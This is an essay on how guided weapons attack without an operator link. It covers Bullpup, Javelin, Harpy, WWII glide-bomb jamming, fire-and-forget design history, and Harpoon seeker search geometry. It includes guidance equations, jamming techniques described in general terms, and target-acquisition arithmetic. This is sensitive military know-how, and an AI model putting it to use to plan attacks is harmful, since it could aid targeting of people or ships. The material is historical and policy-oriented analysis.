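# Fire-and-forget missiles and anti-radar loitering munitions as precedents for weapons that attack without an operator link

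## What does it mean for a weapon to finish an attack without its operator?

A guided weapon is a munition, such as a missile, bomb or torpedo, that can correct its course after launch. Armed forces have used guided weapons since the Second World War. These weapons differ in how long a person stays involved. Some, such as the Bullpup, need a person to steer them all the way to the target. Others, such as the Javelin, carry a seeker, which uses a sensor and processor to detect the target and supply steering data, and need no further help once fired. A few, such as the Harpy, search for targets that nobody has picked out beforehand.

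The Bullpup was an American air-to-ground missile that US aircraft carried in the Vietnam War. The pilot or weapons officer watched flares burning in its tail and steered it by radio until it hit, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Martin Marietta AGM-12C Bullpup B*. With a smaller version, the pilot had to fly in a straight line to keep the missile in view, which gave anti-aircraft gunners an easier target, according to the museum's *Martin AGM-12B Bullpup A*. The larger version had a range of ten miles and a top speed of 1,365 miles per hour, so a shot at full range required at least 26 seconds of steering.

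The Javelin is a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile. The gunner places a cursor over a tank in the sight, the launch unit passes the target to the missile, and the missile locks on before it leaves the tube. It is called fire-and-forget because it then flies up to four kilometres "without external commands or target designation", according to Lockheed Martin, which builds it with Raytheon. The company says the gunner can take cover or move away after firing.

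The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a small expendable aircraft with a warhead. It is a loitering munition, meaning it can wait over an area before attacking. A crew launches it from a canister on land or at sea. It then flies to an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar that fits its criteria. IAI advertises that crews can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

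Manufacturers blur this difference when they describe their weapons. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the Harpy both "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and a Lockheed Martin product card calls the Javelin autonomous too. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns in *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) that missile engineers use "autonomous" for a missile that finds a target already assigned to it, which is a much weaker property than choosing one.

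### Who does what, and until when

Asking which tasks a machine performs is more useful than asking whether it is autonomous. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue that the word "autonomous" means nothing until someone specifies the task, and they list the many tasks in an attack, down to the timing of the detonation. Five are enough here. Detecting means sensing that something is there, and identifying means working out what kind of thing it is. Selecting means choosing that object for attack, tracking means keeping hold of its position, and engaging means applying force to it.

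| | Bullpup | Javelin | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Aircrew, by eye | Gunner, through a day or thermal sight | Seeker |
| Identify | Aircrew | Gunner | Seeker and processor, using criteria loaded before launch |
| Select | Aircrew | Gunner, with the cursor | Weapon, inside an area that people set |
| Track | Aircrew | Missile's seeker | Seeker |
| Engage | Aircrew steer to impact | Gunner fires, missile steers itself | Weapon dives without further orders |
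| Last human say | Just before impact | The moment of firing | The moment of launch |

In the table, the Javelin matches the Bullpup on target selection, but it matches the Harpy in the last row, on whether anyone can still stop the attack. A weapon can therefore let a person choose the target without letting anyone stop the attack, or the reverse. In Lipton (2023), a New York Times article, Scharre compares homing missiles, which people generally cannot call back, to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", where the officer has picked the suspect but no longer controls the dog. Scharre and Horowitz also point out that weapons that cannot be recalled are not new. Nobody could recall a slingstone, and recall became possible only with recent weapons that have communications links.

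Many newer loitering munitions have the opposite profile: software may do much of the target finding, while a person can intervene until almost the end. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reports that manufacturers present these weapons as needing an operator's approval for each strike on a target the system has designated, with a two-way link and an option to call the strike off. SIPRI puts the last chance to abort at a few seconds before impact. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegate at UN talks on autonomous weapons argued that what matters is who determines the target, not the precise moment at which the weapon carries out that decision.

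The Harpy's crew decides where it may attack, what kind of radar it may attack, and when to launch it. They do not know which radar the Harpy will hit, or whether it will find one.

### Where the steering data come from

How long a weapon needs its operator depends mostly on its guidance. Under command guidance, a person or computer outside the missile works out course corrections and sends them to it. The Bullpup received them by radio. Other missiles trail a wire or fibre-optic cable back to the launcher. *Missile Guidance*, an Aerospaceweb explainer, gives the TOW anti-tank missile as an example of wire guidance. Either connection is an operator link, and without it the missile receives no more corrections.

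Homing guidance moves the sensor into the missile. Palumbo's *Guest Editor's Introduction* (2010) to a technical journal's issue on homing missiles divides seekers into semi-active, active and passive types.

A semi-active seeker follows radar or laser energy reflected from a target. The transmitter is outside the missile, usually on or near the launching aircraft, ship or vehicle, and can be far more powerful than any that would fit in the missile. Whoever points the beam largely determines which target the missile hits, and so remains involved in the attack.

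An active seeker carries its own transmitter and detects the echo from the target. Once the seeker has locked on, the missile needs no further input from outside. But transmitters are heavy and use a lot of power, so designers usually use active homing only for the last part of the flight, after some other method has brought the missile close.

A passive seeker picks up heat or radio energy coming from the target. Because the seeker transmits nothing, the target cannot detect that it is being tracked. A passive seeker measures direction well but does not readily measure distance. The Javelin has a passive infrared seeker, and the Harpy has a passive seeker that receives the target radar's transmissions.

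Command and semi-active weapons need support from their own side after launch, while active and passive ones in principle do not. But many missiles switch guidance methods in flight. Palumbo describes a boost phase, a midcourse phase, when the missile can receive outside updates about the target, and a terminal phase that may begin anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. A long-range missile with an active seeker can therefore depend on a link for most of its flight and operate independently only at the end. Passive seekers depend instead on the target continuing to emit.

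Homing also helps accuracy. A missile that rides a beam from its launcher becomes less accurate with distance, as the blog Naval Gazing (2021) explains, whereas a homing missile becomes more accurate as it nears its target.

Some guided weapons fly to a set location instead of homing on an object. A GPS-guided bomb flies to the coordinates where a person believes the target to be, and hits that spot regardless of what is there.

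### Lock-on before and after launch

A seeker has locked on when it is tracking a target. If it locks on before launch, as the Javelin's does, then at the moment of firing it is tracking the object the gunner chose.

Lock-on after launch is used against targets that are out of sight or beyond the seeker's range. In Scharre and Horowitz's description of long-range air combat, the pilot can't see the other aircraft and relies on a computer's interpretation of the radar returns, along with the aircraft's altitude, speed and any friend-or-foe signals. After the pilot decides to attack and fires, the missile flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that matches its parameters. It has no data to distinguish one aircraft from another, so the pilot times and aims the shot so that only the intended aircraft should be inside the acquisition basket, the area the seeker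 covers when it switches on. The pilot's choice of target therefore depends on a prediction of what will be in that area when the missile arrives.

One of the first homing weapons, the German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War, worked this way. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship before firing, because a torpedo fired into empty sea would have been wasted.

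Scharre and Horowitz distinguish homing missiles from loitering munitions by whether a weapon launched without a particular target would be wasted. The HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, can fly 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour. It is in the air for about four and a half minutes, and is useless unless the crew fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy, with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, stays up for at least 2.7 hours and has time to search. SIPRI gives nine hours for a later version, the Harpy NG. The Harpy's sensor and software need not be any more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but it flies for longer and covers more ground, so more can change after a person's last decision. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares such a weapon to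 an airborne mine that lasts only until its fuel runs out.

The British Dual-Mode Brimstone is a fire-and-forget missile, but SIPRI finds that it works very much like a loitering weapon when its operator assigns it an area instead of a target. It then searches that area for armoured vehicles and rejects whatever does not match.

### What jamming can and cannot cut

An enemy can jam a weapon's operator link, its satellite navigation or its seeker, and protection against one does little for the others. People often say that a weapon must work "under jamming" without specifying which of these they mean.

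The most familiar effect of jamming is the loss of the operator link. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he describes how Russian jamming kept cutting Ukrainian pilots off from their attack drones. This is a serious loss because a typical strike mission in that war needs a pilot for every drone, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Some Ukrainian units turned to fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but can be cut. Another solution is software that guides the drone to its target if the link fails in the last kilometre.

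Engineers choose whether a weapon keeps operating after it loses contact with its operator, and some have chosen to make it stop. According to SIPRI, published details of Israel's Trophy, which shoots down rockets aimed at vehicles, suggest that when it is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, it shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator.

A weapon with no operator link can still rely on satellite navigation, such as GPS, to reach the right place. SIPRI describes autonomous loitering weapons as flying to their search area by GPS coordinates or pre-programmed routes. If GPS fails on the way, a weapon that depends on it may search somewhere its crew never intended. Palladyne AI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition*, a sales page, claims that the weapon can operate where satellite navigation is unavailable.

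The enemy can also try to defeat the seeker with decoys, false signals or anything else that hides or imitates the target. Scharre and Horowitz describe a constant race between these countermeasures and the processors designed to overcome them. Lockheed Martin lists resistance to countermeasures among the Javelin's features, which implies that independence from the operator does not make the missile immune. Atherton cites a UN research institute's finding that misleading data can misdirect an autonomous system, and adds that an enemy might send a loitering munition back to where it came from.

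Removing the operator link prevents only the failures caused by losing that link. It can make problems with the seeker worse, because no operator can notice that a fire-and-forget missile is homing on a decoy.

### Two phrases from the debate

Diplomats and lawyers use "select and engage" to mean choosing a particular object to attack and then applying force to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US military defines autonomous weapons as those that can do both without further human intervention, and it classes fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has identified the target. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), uses "identify, select, and engage" instead.

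"Meaningful human control" is roughly the idea that people should understand and direct an attack well enough to be responsible for it. The GGE's draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the two phrases as interchangeable. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's chair has asked whether people can exercise such control before a system selects its target, which is the only time they can exercise it over the Harpy.

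Governments have not agreed on what the rules should require. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, they failed to authorise treaty negotiations and gave the GGE two more years to draft a text, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Meanwhile the weapons have changed, and in the interview Horowitz compares an older kind with a newer one. In the older case, a pilot who believes a radar is a legitimate target fires a missile that homes in on it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, even though the radar might be on the roof of a school. Militaries have used weapons of this kind since the 1980s. In the newer case, the weapon flies to an area and runs an image classifier, a program trained on example pictures, until something registers as a Russian tank. This is learned target recognition, in which a trained model replaces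 rules or signatures written by engineers.

Neither weapon can be called back, so the lack of a link cannot be what separates them. The older weapons may have been acceptable because a person chose the target, because the flight was short, because radars are unusually distinctive targets, or for a less creditable reason, such as a lack of scrutiny. Which of these reasons explain their acceptance, and do they also apply to weapons with learned target recognition?

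## Why did designers remove the operator's link from guided weapons?

When engineers and officers later explained why they wanted missiles that guide themselves, they talked mostly about the danger to the person steering. The war in Ukraine makes jamming look like the obvious reason to remove the operator's link, and jamming did trouble the first radio-steered weapons, but American designers were working on seekers before anyone had jammed one.

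### Jamming the German glide bombs

In the summer of 1943 German bombers began attacking Allied ships with two radio-steered weapons. The Hs 293 was a rocket-boosted glider with a ten-foot wingspan, for use against merchant ships and unarmoured warships. Bombers dropped the Fritz X, a 3,000-pound bomb for use against armoured ships, from about 20,000 feet. According to Price (1985), *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques in the USA*, a bomb aimer in the aircraft steered either weapon with a small joystick, and a transmitter sent his commands on one of 18 channels between 48 and 50 megahertz. He watched a flare in the weapon's tail and tried to keep it lined up with the ship. The commands were tones, according to C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine. One pair, at 1,000 and 1,500 hertz, alternated about ten times a second, and the weapon turned left or right depending on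 which tone dominated. A higher-frequency pair controlled its elevation.

The bombs did great damage at first. On 9 September 1943, two Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma*, which was on its way to join the Allies. *Fritz X* (Cox, 2018) puts the death toll at 1,393. C.I.C. estimates that nearly half the bombs used against the Salerno landings, which began the same day, hit a ship or damaged one with a near miss.

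Lutz (1944), in *General Instructions for Guided Missile Countermeasure Systems*, explained to US Navy crews two ways to attack the link. A jammer could block the bomb's receiver with a strong signal or with noise, but only while the jammer stayed on the right channel. It could also imitate the control tones and steer the bomb away. A short burst of false commands might be enough, but the crew had to know exactly how the Germans modulated their signal. The bomb was usually in the air for less than a minute, so crews trained to find and jam the signal within fifteen seconds. The bomb's aerial made jamming harder because it was more sensitive to signals from above, where the bomber was.

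The first Allied jammers transmitted on the wrong frequencies. According to C.I.C., they seemed to improve morale but not to affect the missiles' accuracy. By 26 November 1943, two American escort ships had jammers that covered the right band. That day, 21 bombers carrying two glider bombs each attacked a convoy off Algeria. Price found that the jammer operators could not deal with every channel at once, and a bomb sank the troopship *Rohna*. It killed 1,179 people, according to figures in Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4*.

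Sailors on deck that day were certain that several other bombs had gone out of control when the jamming started. Lutz, an engineer at the Naval Research Laboratory, distrusted such early reports. So many Hs 293s were defective that a crew could easily see one fall and wrongly credit the jammer. Nobody had yet matched the start of jamming to a change in a bomb's flight.

By August 1944 the bombs had become much less effective. Off southern France, where more than sixty Allied ships carried jammers, the Germans launched about twenty bombs and hit one ship. But more than the jammers had changed since Salerno. At Anzio, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the Allies also relied on fighters, smoke screens and heavier anti-aircraft fire. Price considers fighter cover the main thing that limited the bombs' effectiveness from the autumn of 1943, and describes the jammers as a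 useful "last chance" defence. Naval Gazing attributes the end of the campaign to the bombers' losses over Normandy. C.I.C., written for the navy that had built the jammers, cites "a combination of reasons" that included jamming. Bollinger, in *Warriors and Wizards*, also credits jamming only in part.

The fighters and guns did so well because a bomber had to hold its path while its crew steered a bomb. Price interviewed Paul Balke, the flight engineer of a Dornier that attacked ships off Anzio in early 1944. Its observer released the first bomb about seven kilometres from a ship and steered it for some 50 seconds, while the aircraft flew straight through heavy fire. The crew could take evasive action only after the bomb hit. On the next run, tracer and smoke hid the bomb's flare. The observer lost sight of it, and the bomb almost certainly fell into the sea, even though the radio may have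 been working perfectly.

German engineers responded to the jamming by designing a version of the Hs 293 that received the operator's commands through a wire instead of by radio, but it never entered service. Some Ukrainian units now use fibre-optic cable in much the same way.

### The Bat

The US Navy's Bat, which entered combat in 1945, was a glide bomb with an active radar seeker and no operator link. NIST, the American standards institute, which had a different name when it developed the Bat, calls it the first fully automated guided missile used in combat. According to *Controlled by Radar*, a press report from December 1945, the crew sighted a ship, pointed the Bat in the right direction and pressed a button. It could follow one ship in a convoy even if the ship changed course. Patrol bombers launched it from beyond the range of anti-aircraft guns and could then turn away, according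 to Radio News' *Guided Missiles* (1948).

American researchers began developing radar-guided glide bombs for the Navy in 1942, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. That was at least a year before the Hs 293 saw combat, so the German experience with jamming cannot have started this line of work. One of the first of these bombs, the Pelican, was semi-active, meaning the launching aircraft had to keep its radar on the target. The Bat carried its own transmitter. An American homing torpedo, "Fido", was already hunting German submarines by sound in May 1943, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary.

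The Americans also kept using radio links despite jamming. In 1944 they tested the GB-4, a bomb that sent television pictures to an operator in the launching aircraft, according to *From World War II to Drone Wars* (2025). American pilots in Vietnam steered the Bullpup missile by radio, twenty years after the US Navy had learned to jam radio-steered bombs.

In 1948 the Navy tried the Bat against an obsolete battleship, with very disappointing results. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* attributes them partly to interference from the radar signals of other ships and aircraft.

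### Protecting the launcher

Designers explained their reasons more fully once electronics had made small self-guiding missiles practical. In *Fire-and-forget tactical missiles*, DeMeis (1984) reported the views of American engineers, officials and a retired general. Soldiers would no longer have to keep a laser on the target, which exposes them throughout the missile's flight, and pilots would no longer have to hold a radar beam on it, which limits how they can manoeuvre. He mentions only after these advantages that such missiles make less use of vulnerable data links.

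In air combat, the change came when the AMRAAM replaced the Sparrow. Engineers designed the Sparrow in the 1950s around vacuum tubes, and could not fit a good enough radar transmitter into the missile along with the receiver. The fighter therefore had to illuminate the target with its radar until the missile arrived. By the 1980s the US military expected to fight larger air forces, and a fighter that could attack only one aircraft at a time would be at a disadvantage. Microelectronics made it possible to put a whole radar into the nose of the AMRAAM, which weighed 327 pounds to the Sparrow's 514. A pilot could now fire at several aircraft and manoeuvre while the missiles were in flight.

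The German bombs had the same limit. Each needed its own channel and bomb aimer for the whole flight, and Balke's aircraft had to finish with one bomb before it could use the other. This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that operator workload was a motive, and even here people complained more about what steering stopped the crew from doing than about how hard it was.

Anti-tank missiles are a better test of whether radio jamming was the main worry, because many of the older ones were guided through a wire, which radio jamming could not affect. The gunner of a wire-guided missile such as the TOW has to keep the sight on the tank until impact, and during that time the tank's crew or nearby infantry may see and shoot the gunner. A Javelin gunner can move as soon as the missile is launched. If radio jamming had been the main worry, armies could have kept using wire.

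A programme manager who spoke to DeMeis thought that, for this reason, self-guidance would matter more against tanks than in the air. AMRAAMs don't make a fighter any harder to see, but self-guided anti-tank missiles would let an army hide its launchers better and avoid exposing a soldier or a helicopter to point a laser. He conceded that drones, and sights mounted above a helicopter's rotor, would also reduce the danger, but only somewhat.

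Distance was another reason. The US Army was developing a small munition with a radar seeker, six of which would travel in one rocket and attack groups of tanks up to tens of kilometres away. No gunner can see a tank at that range. An aircraft crew could in principle fly close enough to steer each munition, but that would again put a crew in danger and would be too slow against a large formation.

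### The Wasp and the price of independence

The military also weighed independence against cost. The Wasp, one of the weapons in dispute, was an American air-launched anti-tank missile that could lock on to a tank after launch. Pilots using the Maverick, an existing missile that locked on before launch, might have to climb into view and point the aircraft almost straight at the target. The Wasp would have spared them this dangerous manoeuvre, but the government cancelled it. A former Air Force general told DeMeis that the Wasp's features were desirable and workable, but that lock-on after launch had made it too expensive. He thought even the Maverick was a waste of money against a truck far behind the front.

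A Defense Department official worried less about whether the technology would work than about its price, asking "can it be cheaply mass-produced?" The military was not convinced it could. The official added that the services could not afford to fire enough of these weapons in trials to gain confidence in them. The AMRAAM cost $340,000 a missile, more than three times as much as a Sparrow, and DeMeis warned that the government might order it in quantity before testing was complete.

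Chuck McKinley, a vice-president at the missile maker Vought, questioned whether ground forces needed self-guidance at all. He cared about whether the launcher survived at a reasonable cost, and a very fast missile might achieve that by shortening the time its crew spent guiding it. McKinley ran Vought's work on very fast missiles, so he had a commercial interest in this argument. It is still sound if the aim is to protect the crew, since removing the link is one of several ways to do that.

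None of the people DeMeis quoted objected that a missile locking on after launch might choose the wrong target. The general even complained that the makers of a targeting pod had raised its cost by trying to distinguish tanks from trucks, when finding a group of vehicles would have been enough.

### Why the links came back

The AMRAAM, which DeMeis called a "fire-and-sometimes-forget bird", removed the need for constant illumination but kept a radio link. It flies on inertial guidance until its seeker switches on. A missile that averages one kilometre a second takes 25 seconds to fly 25 kilometres, and in that time a jet flying at 300 metres a second covers 7.5 kilometres. If the fighter's radar shows the target turning away, the fighter can send the missile a new position.

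With this design, losing the link does not stop the attack. The missile continues to the last position it received and searches there. It may miss, or its seeker may find another aircraft if the sky is crowded.

The alternative is to let the missile search a wider area. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing, it searched an area based on how far the ship could have sailed since launch, according to Work. For a distant ship, that area could be large. An update narrows the search, so the missile is more likely to hit the intended ship and less likely to hit a different one.

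Links also let people change their minds. Later land-attack versions of the Tomahawk have a satellite link through which a crew can send the missile to a different target. The same kind of link can carry an order to abort, but designers then have to decide what the weapon should do if it receives no signal. An enemy who jams the link can prevent anyone from cancelling the attack if the weapon attacks by default, or can stop the attack if the weapon needs confirmation. Without a signal, a missile like the AMRAAM continues, whereas a Trophy on an unmanned vehicle appears to shut down.

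US policy restricts the choice for some weapons. Work quotes the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which bars semi-autonomous weapons from selecting and engaging targets that no operator has chosen. For weapons on unmanned platforms, the directive states that this rule applies when communications are lost. A missile that loses contact may therefore continue towards a target an operator has already chosen, but it may not select a new one and attack it.

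The LOCAAS was an American loitering munition that could search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence officials feared that it would attack the wrong thing, especially on long searches over large areas. Work writes that a data link could have dealt with this but would have raised the cost and created "new operational vulnerabilities". The Pentagon declined to add one and gave up the weapon before it entered service.

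### How much does link denial explain?

Jamming explains only a modest part of why designers removed the operator's link. It helped to defeat the German glide bombs, and designers in the 1980s did count less reliance on data links as an advantage. But work on homing weapons began before that jamming, and the missiles that the AMRAAM and the Javelin improved on did not take their steering commands by radio. Link denial explains more if it also includes links lost to distance, terrain or the destruction of the launcher. Even then, designers and users mainly wanted to protect the aircraft or the gunner and, in air combat, to attack several targets at once.

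A pilot who flies an attack drone from a shelter several kilometres away is in much less danger than Balke's crew was. Protecting the operator is therefore a weaker reason to remove the link from a drone than it was for the Bat or the Javelin, and the case for removing it rests more on jamming and the shortage of pilots.

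## How does a fire-and-forget missile find its target?

Steering a missile into an object its seeker is already tracking takes very little information, and engineers have done it in much the same way for more than fifty years. Getting the seeker to track the right object is harder, and how hard depends on how far the target could have moved since a person last saw it and on what else is nearby.

### One attack, from sighting to impact

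The American Harpoon and the French Exocet are anti-ship missiles that entered service in the 1970s. Both carry an active radar seeker and lock on after launch, so a warship can fire a Harpoon, for example, at another ship beyond the horizon.

The attack starts with a cue, a report of the target's position. An aircraft might provide it, since the launching ship's own radar generally cannot detect a ship beyond the horizon. The crew sets the missile's course and chooses how far from the target's expected position the missile will switch on its radar. A rocket booster launches the missile and drops away, and a small jet engine takes over.

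For most of its flight, the missile holds its course by measuring its own motion, without searching for the target. Its instruments are less accurate than a full inertial navigation system but good enough for the distances involved, according to *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, an entry in the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Even if the crew has chosen a particular ship, they give the missile only a position.

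At the preset distance, the radar switches on and scans the water ahead. The seeker has to separate the echoes of solid objects from those of waves, and it may find several objects. It applies whatever tests its designers gave it, locks on to one echo, then tracks it and steers towards it. The first Harpoons climbed to about 1,800 metres at this point and dived on the ship, while a version delivered from 1982 stayed low. The fuze detonates the warhead shortly after impact, to give it time to penetrate. If the radar finds no target, the missile destroys itself.

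The Exocet works in much the same way. It navigates by its own instruments and turns on its radar late in the flight, according to Seaforces Online's *MM40 Exocet SSM missile*. CSIS gives the range of the air-launched version as 50 to 70 kilometres, depending on the aircraft's speed and altitude.

### Steering

Many homing missiles steer by a rule called proportional navigation:

commanded acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

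The line of sight is the straight line from the missile to the target, the closing speed is how fast the distance between them is shrinking, and N is a number the designers choose. Sailors use the same principle to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer while staying on the same bearing, the two ships are going to hit each other. The missile puts itself on a collision course by turning until the target's bearing stops changing, and it turns harder when the line of sight rotates faster.

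Suppose N is 3, the missile is closing at 300 metres per second and the line of sight is rotating by one degree (0.0175 radians) per second. The commanded acceleration is 3 × 300 × 0.0175, or about 16 metres per second squared, which is 1.6 times the acceleration of gravity. As the missile turns onto a collision course, the rotation slows, so the commanded acceleration falls.

*Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) derives the rule from the geometry. If the line of sight is not rotating and the distance is shrinking, the missile will reach the target, as long as the target cannot accelerate away along that line faster than the missile can follow. The paper then shows that N, which sets how strongly the missile responds to rotation, must be greater than 2 to keep the rotation at zero, because with a smaller value the rotation grows instead of dying away.

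The rule also corrects for errors in the crew's prediction, since the target is usually some distance from its predicted position when the seeker first detects it. Palumbo and colleagues split this error into two parts. The part along the line of sight only makes the impact earlier or later, so the missile has to remove only the sideways part.

This method has lasted partly because it needs little data. A seeker measures the rotation directly, and a radar seeker can get the closing speed from the Doppler shift of the echo. Infrared seekers have trouble measuring closing speed, so their designers need another way to estimate it. The equation includes nothing about what the target is, so a missile will steer into a decoy or a fishing boat as accurately as into a warship.

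### The acquisition basket

A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes 300 seconds to cover 90 kilometres. A ship moving at 15 metres per second, or about 29 knots, can travel 4.5 kilometres in that time. If the crew knew the ship's exact position at launch but not its heading, the ship could be anywhere within 4.5 kilometres of that position when the missile arrives, an area of about 64 square kilometres.

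The radius of the circle is the ship's speed multiplied by the time since the ship was last seen, so the area grows with the square of that time. The last sighting may have been well before launch. If it was ten minutes old when the crew fired, the ship has had 900 seconds to move instead of 300. It could then be 13.5 kilometres away, and the circle covers about 570 square kilometres, nine times the earlier area.

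A 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article on targeting beyond the horizon uses similar arithmetic for a reconnaissance drone. The radius of the drone's search circle is an initial radius plus the target's estimated speed multiplied by the age of the data. An error in the original sighting therefore makes the circle larger from the start.

These areas are large even by the standards of loitering munitions. The LOCAAS, a loitering munition that the Pentagon abandoned, could search about 160 square kilometres. A missile fired at a ship last seen ten minutes earlier may have to search more than three times that area. Open sea usually contains fewer things to hit by mistake than a battlefield, so the risk need not be three times as great. Still, the size of the search area does not reliably distinguish homing missiles from loitering munitions.

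The circle is a worst case, because crews often know something about where a ship is going. If they know its heading to within 30 degrees on either side, it must be in one sixth of the circle, which is about 11 square kilometres in the first example. Doubling the missile's speed halves the flight time and cuts the area to a quarter. Later Harpoons can fly an indirect route that conceals where the launching ship is, but this gives the target longer to move. If the missile receives an updated target position during the flight, the area depends only on how far the ship could have moved since that update. Sending such updates is one use for the two-way link on the Harpoon version that the US Navy introduced in 2017.

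The acquisition basket has to cover the places where the ship might be, and how well it does so depends on when the radar switches on. A seeker that can look 20 degrees to either side covers a strip about 15 kilometres wide when it is 20 kilometres from the predicted position, but only about 7 kilometres wide at 10 kilometres. By then the ship in the first example could have moved 4 kilometres to either side, so the seeker might miss it. Crews may still prefer to switch on late, because this reduces the risk that enemy jamming or decoys will fool the seeker, but they can do so only if they know the target's position well.

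When a crew knows a target's direction but not its distance, it can fire the Harpoon in a mode called bearing-only launch. The missile's radar is on from the beginning and scans 45 degrees to either side of the flight path, covering a width of 20 kilometres at a point 10 kilometres ahead. The missile may therefore attack a ship that the crew did not know was there.

### What three designs leave to the machine

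A Javelin gunner does most of the targeting that a Harpoon's seeker has to do automatically. The U.S. Army's 2013 Javelin manual divides the gunner's task into four steps. The gunner detects a vehicle, classifies it as wheeled or tracked, recognises it as a tank or a troop carrier, and identifies whose it is. The last step matters because the enemy may use the same vehicles as an ally.

The gunner then activates the missile's seeker, which takes about ten seconds to cool down and produce an image. Brackets called track gates appear on the display, and the gunner fits them around the vehicle's hull, leaving out the gun barrel. Once the seeker has locked on, the flashing brackets and crosshairs become solid, and the gunner can fire. The seeker's image is coarser than the one in the gunner's main sight, but according to the manual this does not matter because "the gunner already knows what the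 target is".

The Javelin's seeker has a field of view one degree wide and one degree high, which covers a square about 35 metres across at 2,000 metres. The missile takes 14 seconds to fly that far. The seeker stays pointed at the vehicle throughout the flight, so it does not have to find the vehicle again if the vehicle moves. It only has to avoid losing the vehicle or drifting onto something else. According to the manual, gunners should consider whether the vehicle could reach cover before the missile arrives.

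Sensor-fuzed submunitions are small weapons that a shell or bomb releases over a group of vehicles, and each one selects its own target. The Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that carry two submunitions each. A submunition spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a tightening spiral. If it detects something that matches an armoured vehicle, it fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's thin roof. It is designed to destroy itself if it finds no target. The treaty that bans cluster munitions exempts some weapons of this type.

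The American CBU-105, a guided bomb, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It releases 40 submunitions, called skeets, which use laser and infrared sensors to search for armoured vehicles. Work writes that one bomb is most effective against vehicles spread over an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and that US forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq "with devastating effect". The Pentagon counts it as semi-autonomous because a person selects the group of vehicles, although nobody decides which vehicle each skeet will hit.

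| | Javelin | Harpoon or Exocet | CBU-105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew chooses | One vehicle, visible in the sight | Usually a ship, which they describe to the missile by its position | A group of vehicles |
| What the machine has to do | Keep tracking that vehicle | Find a ship near the position | Find armoured vehicles and pick one for each skeet |
| Area in which it looks | About 35 by 35 metres at 2,000 metres | About 64 square kilometres in the first example | About 460 by 150 metres |
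| Time since a person last looked | 14 seconds at 2,000 metres | At least 5 minutes in the first example | The bomb's flight time, plus the age of the sighting |

The CBU-105 searches an area about 900 times smaller than the one in the Harpoon example, so a crew can more easily know what is inside. The weapon is also easier to waste, because a vehicle moving at ten metres per second leaves an area 460 metres long in less than a minute. Such weapons therefore suit vehicles that have stopped or whose movements the crew can predict.

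How much of a missile's targeting is automated can also depend on how its crew uses it. The Dual-Mode Brimstone can search an area for a target on its own or follow a laser that a person points at one vehicle. An observer who saw the missile hit a tank could not tell from the impact whether a person had chosen that tank.

### Choosing among several ships

An anti-ship seeker uses a range gate to exclude echoes from anything nearer or farther than set limits. In *An analytical high value target acquisition model*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Becker (1986) models how this affects an attack on an important ship, such as an aircraft carrier, with escorts around it.

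In the model the missile searches a rectangle of sea. The range gate sets how deep it is, and the seeker's field of view sets its width. The seeker considers the ships it detects in order, from near to far, and has some probability of accepting each one. An escort in front of the carrier may therefore attract the missile first. If escorts lie at random around the carrier, the probability that the missile passes all those in front of it is

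e^(−density × width × distance × acceptance probability)

where the distance runs from the near edge of the range gate to the carrier.

Becker gives the example of eight escorts within 12 nautical miles of the carrier, a density of 0.0177 per square nautical mile. If the rectangle is ten nautical miles wide and the carrier is five nautical miles beyond its near edge, a seeker that accepts any ship it detects has a 41 per cent chance of getting past the escorts. A seeker that recognises escorts well enough to accept only one in five of them has an 84 per cent chance.

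A tighter gate would also help. If its near edge is only two miles in front of the carrier, even the indiscriminate seeker gets past the escorts 70 per cent of the time. But if the crew has misjudged the carrier's distance by more than two miles, the carrier may be outside the gate, and the missile might then attack an escort or nothing. The crew has to choose the setting before launch, and the best choice depends on how accurately they know the target's position.

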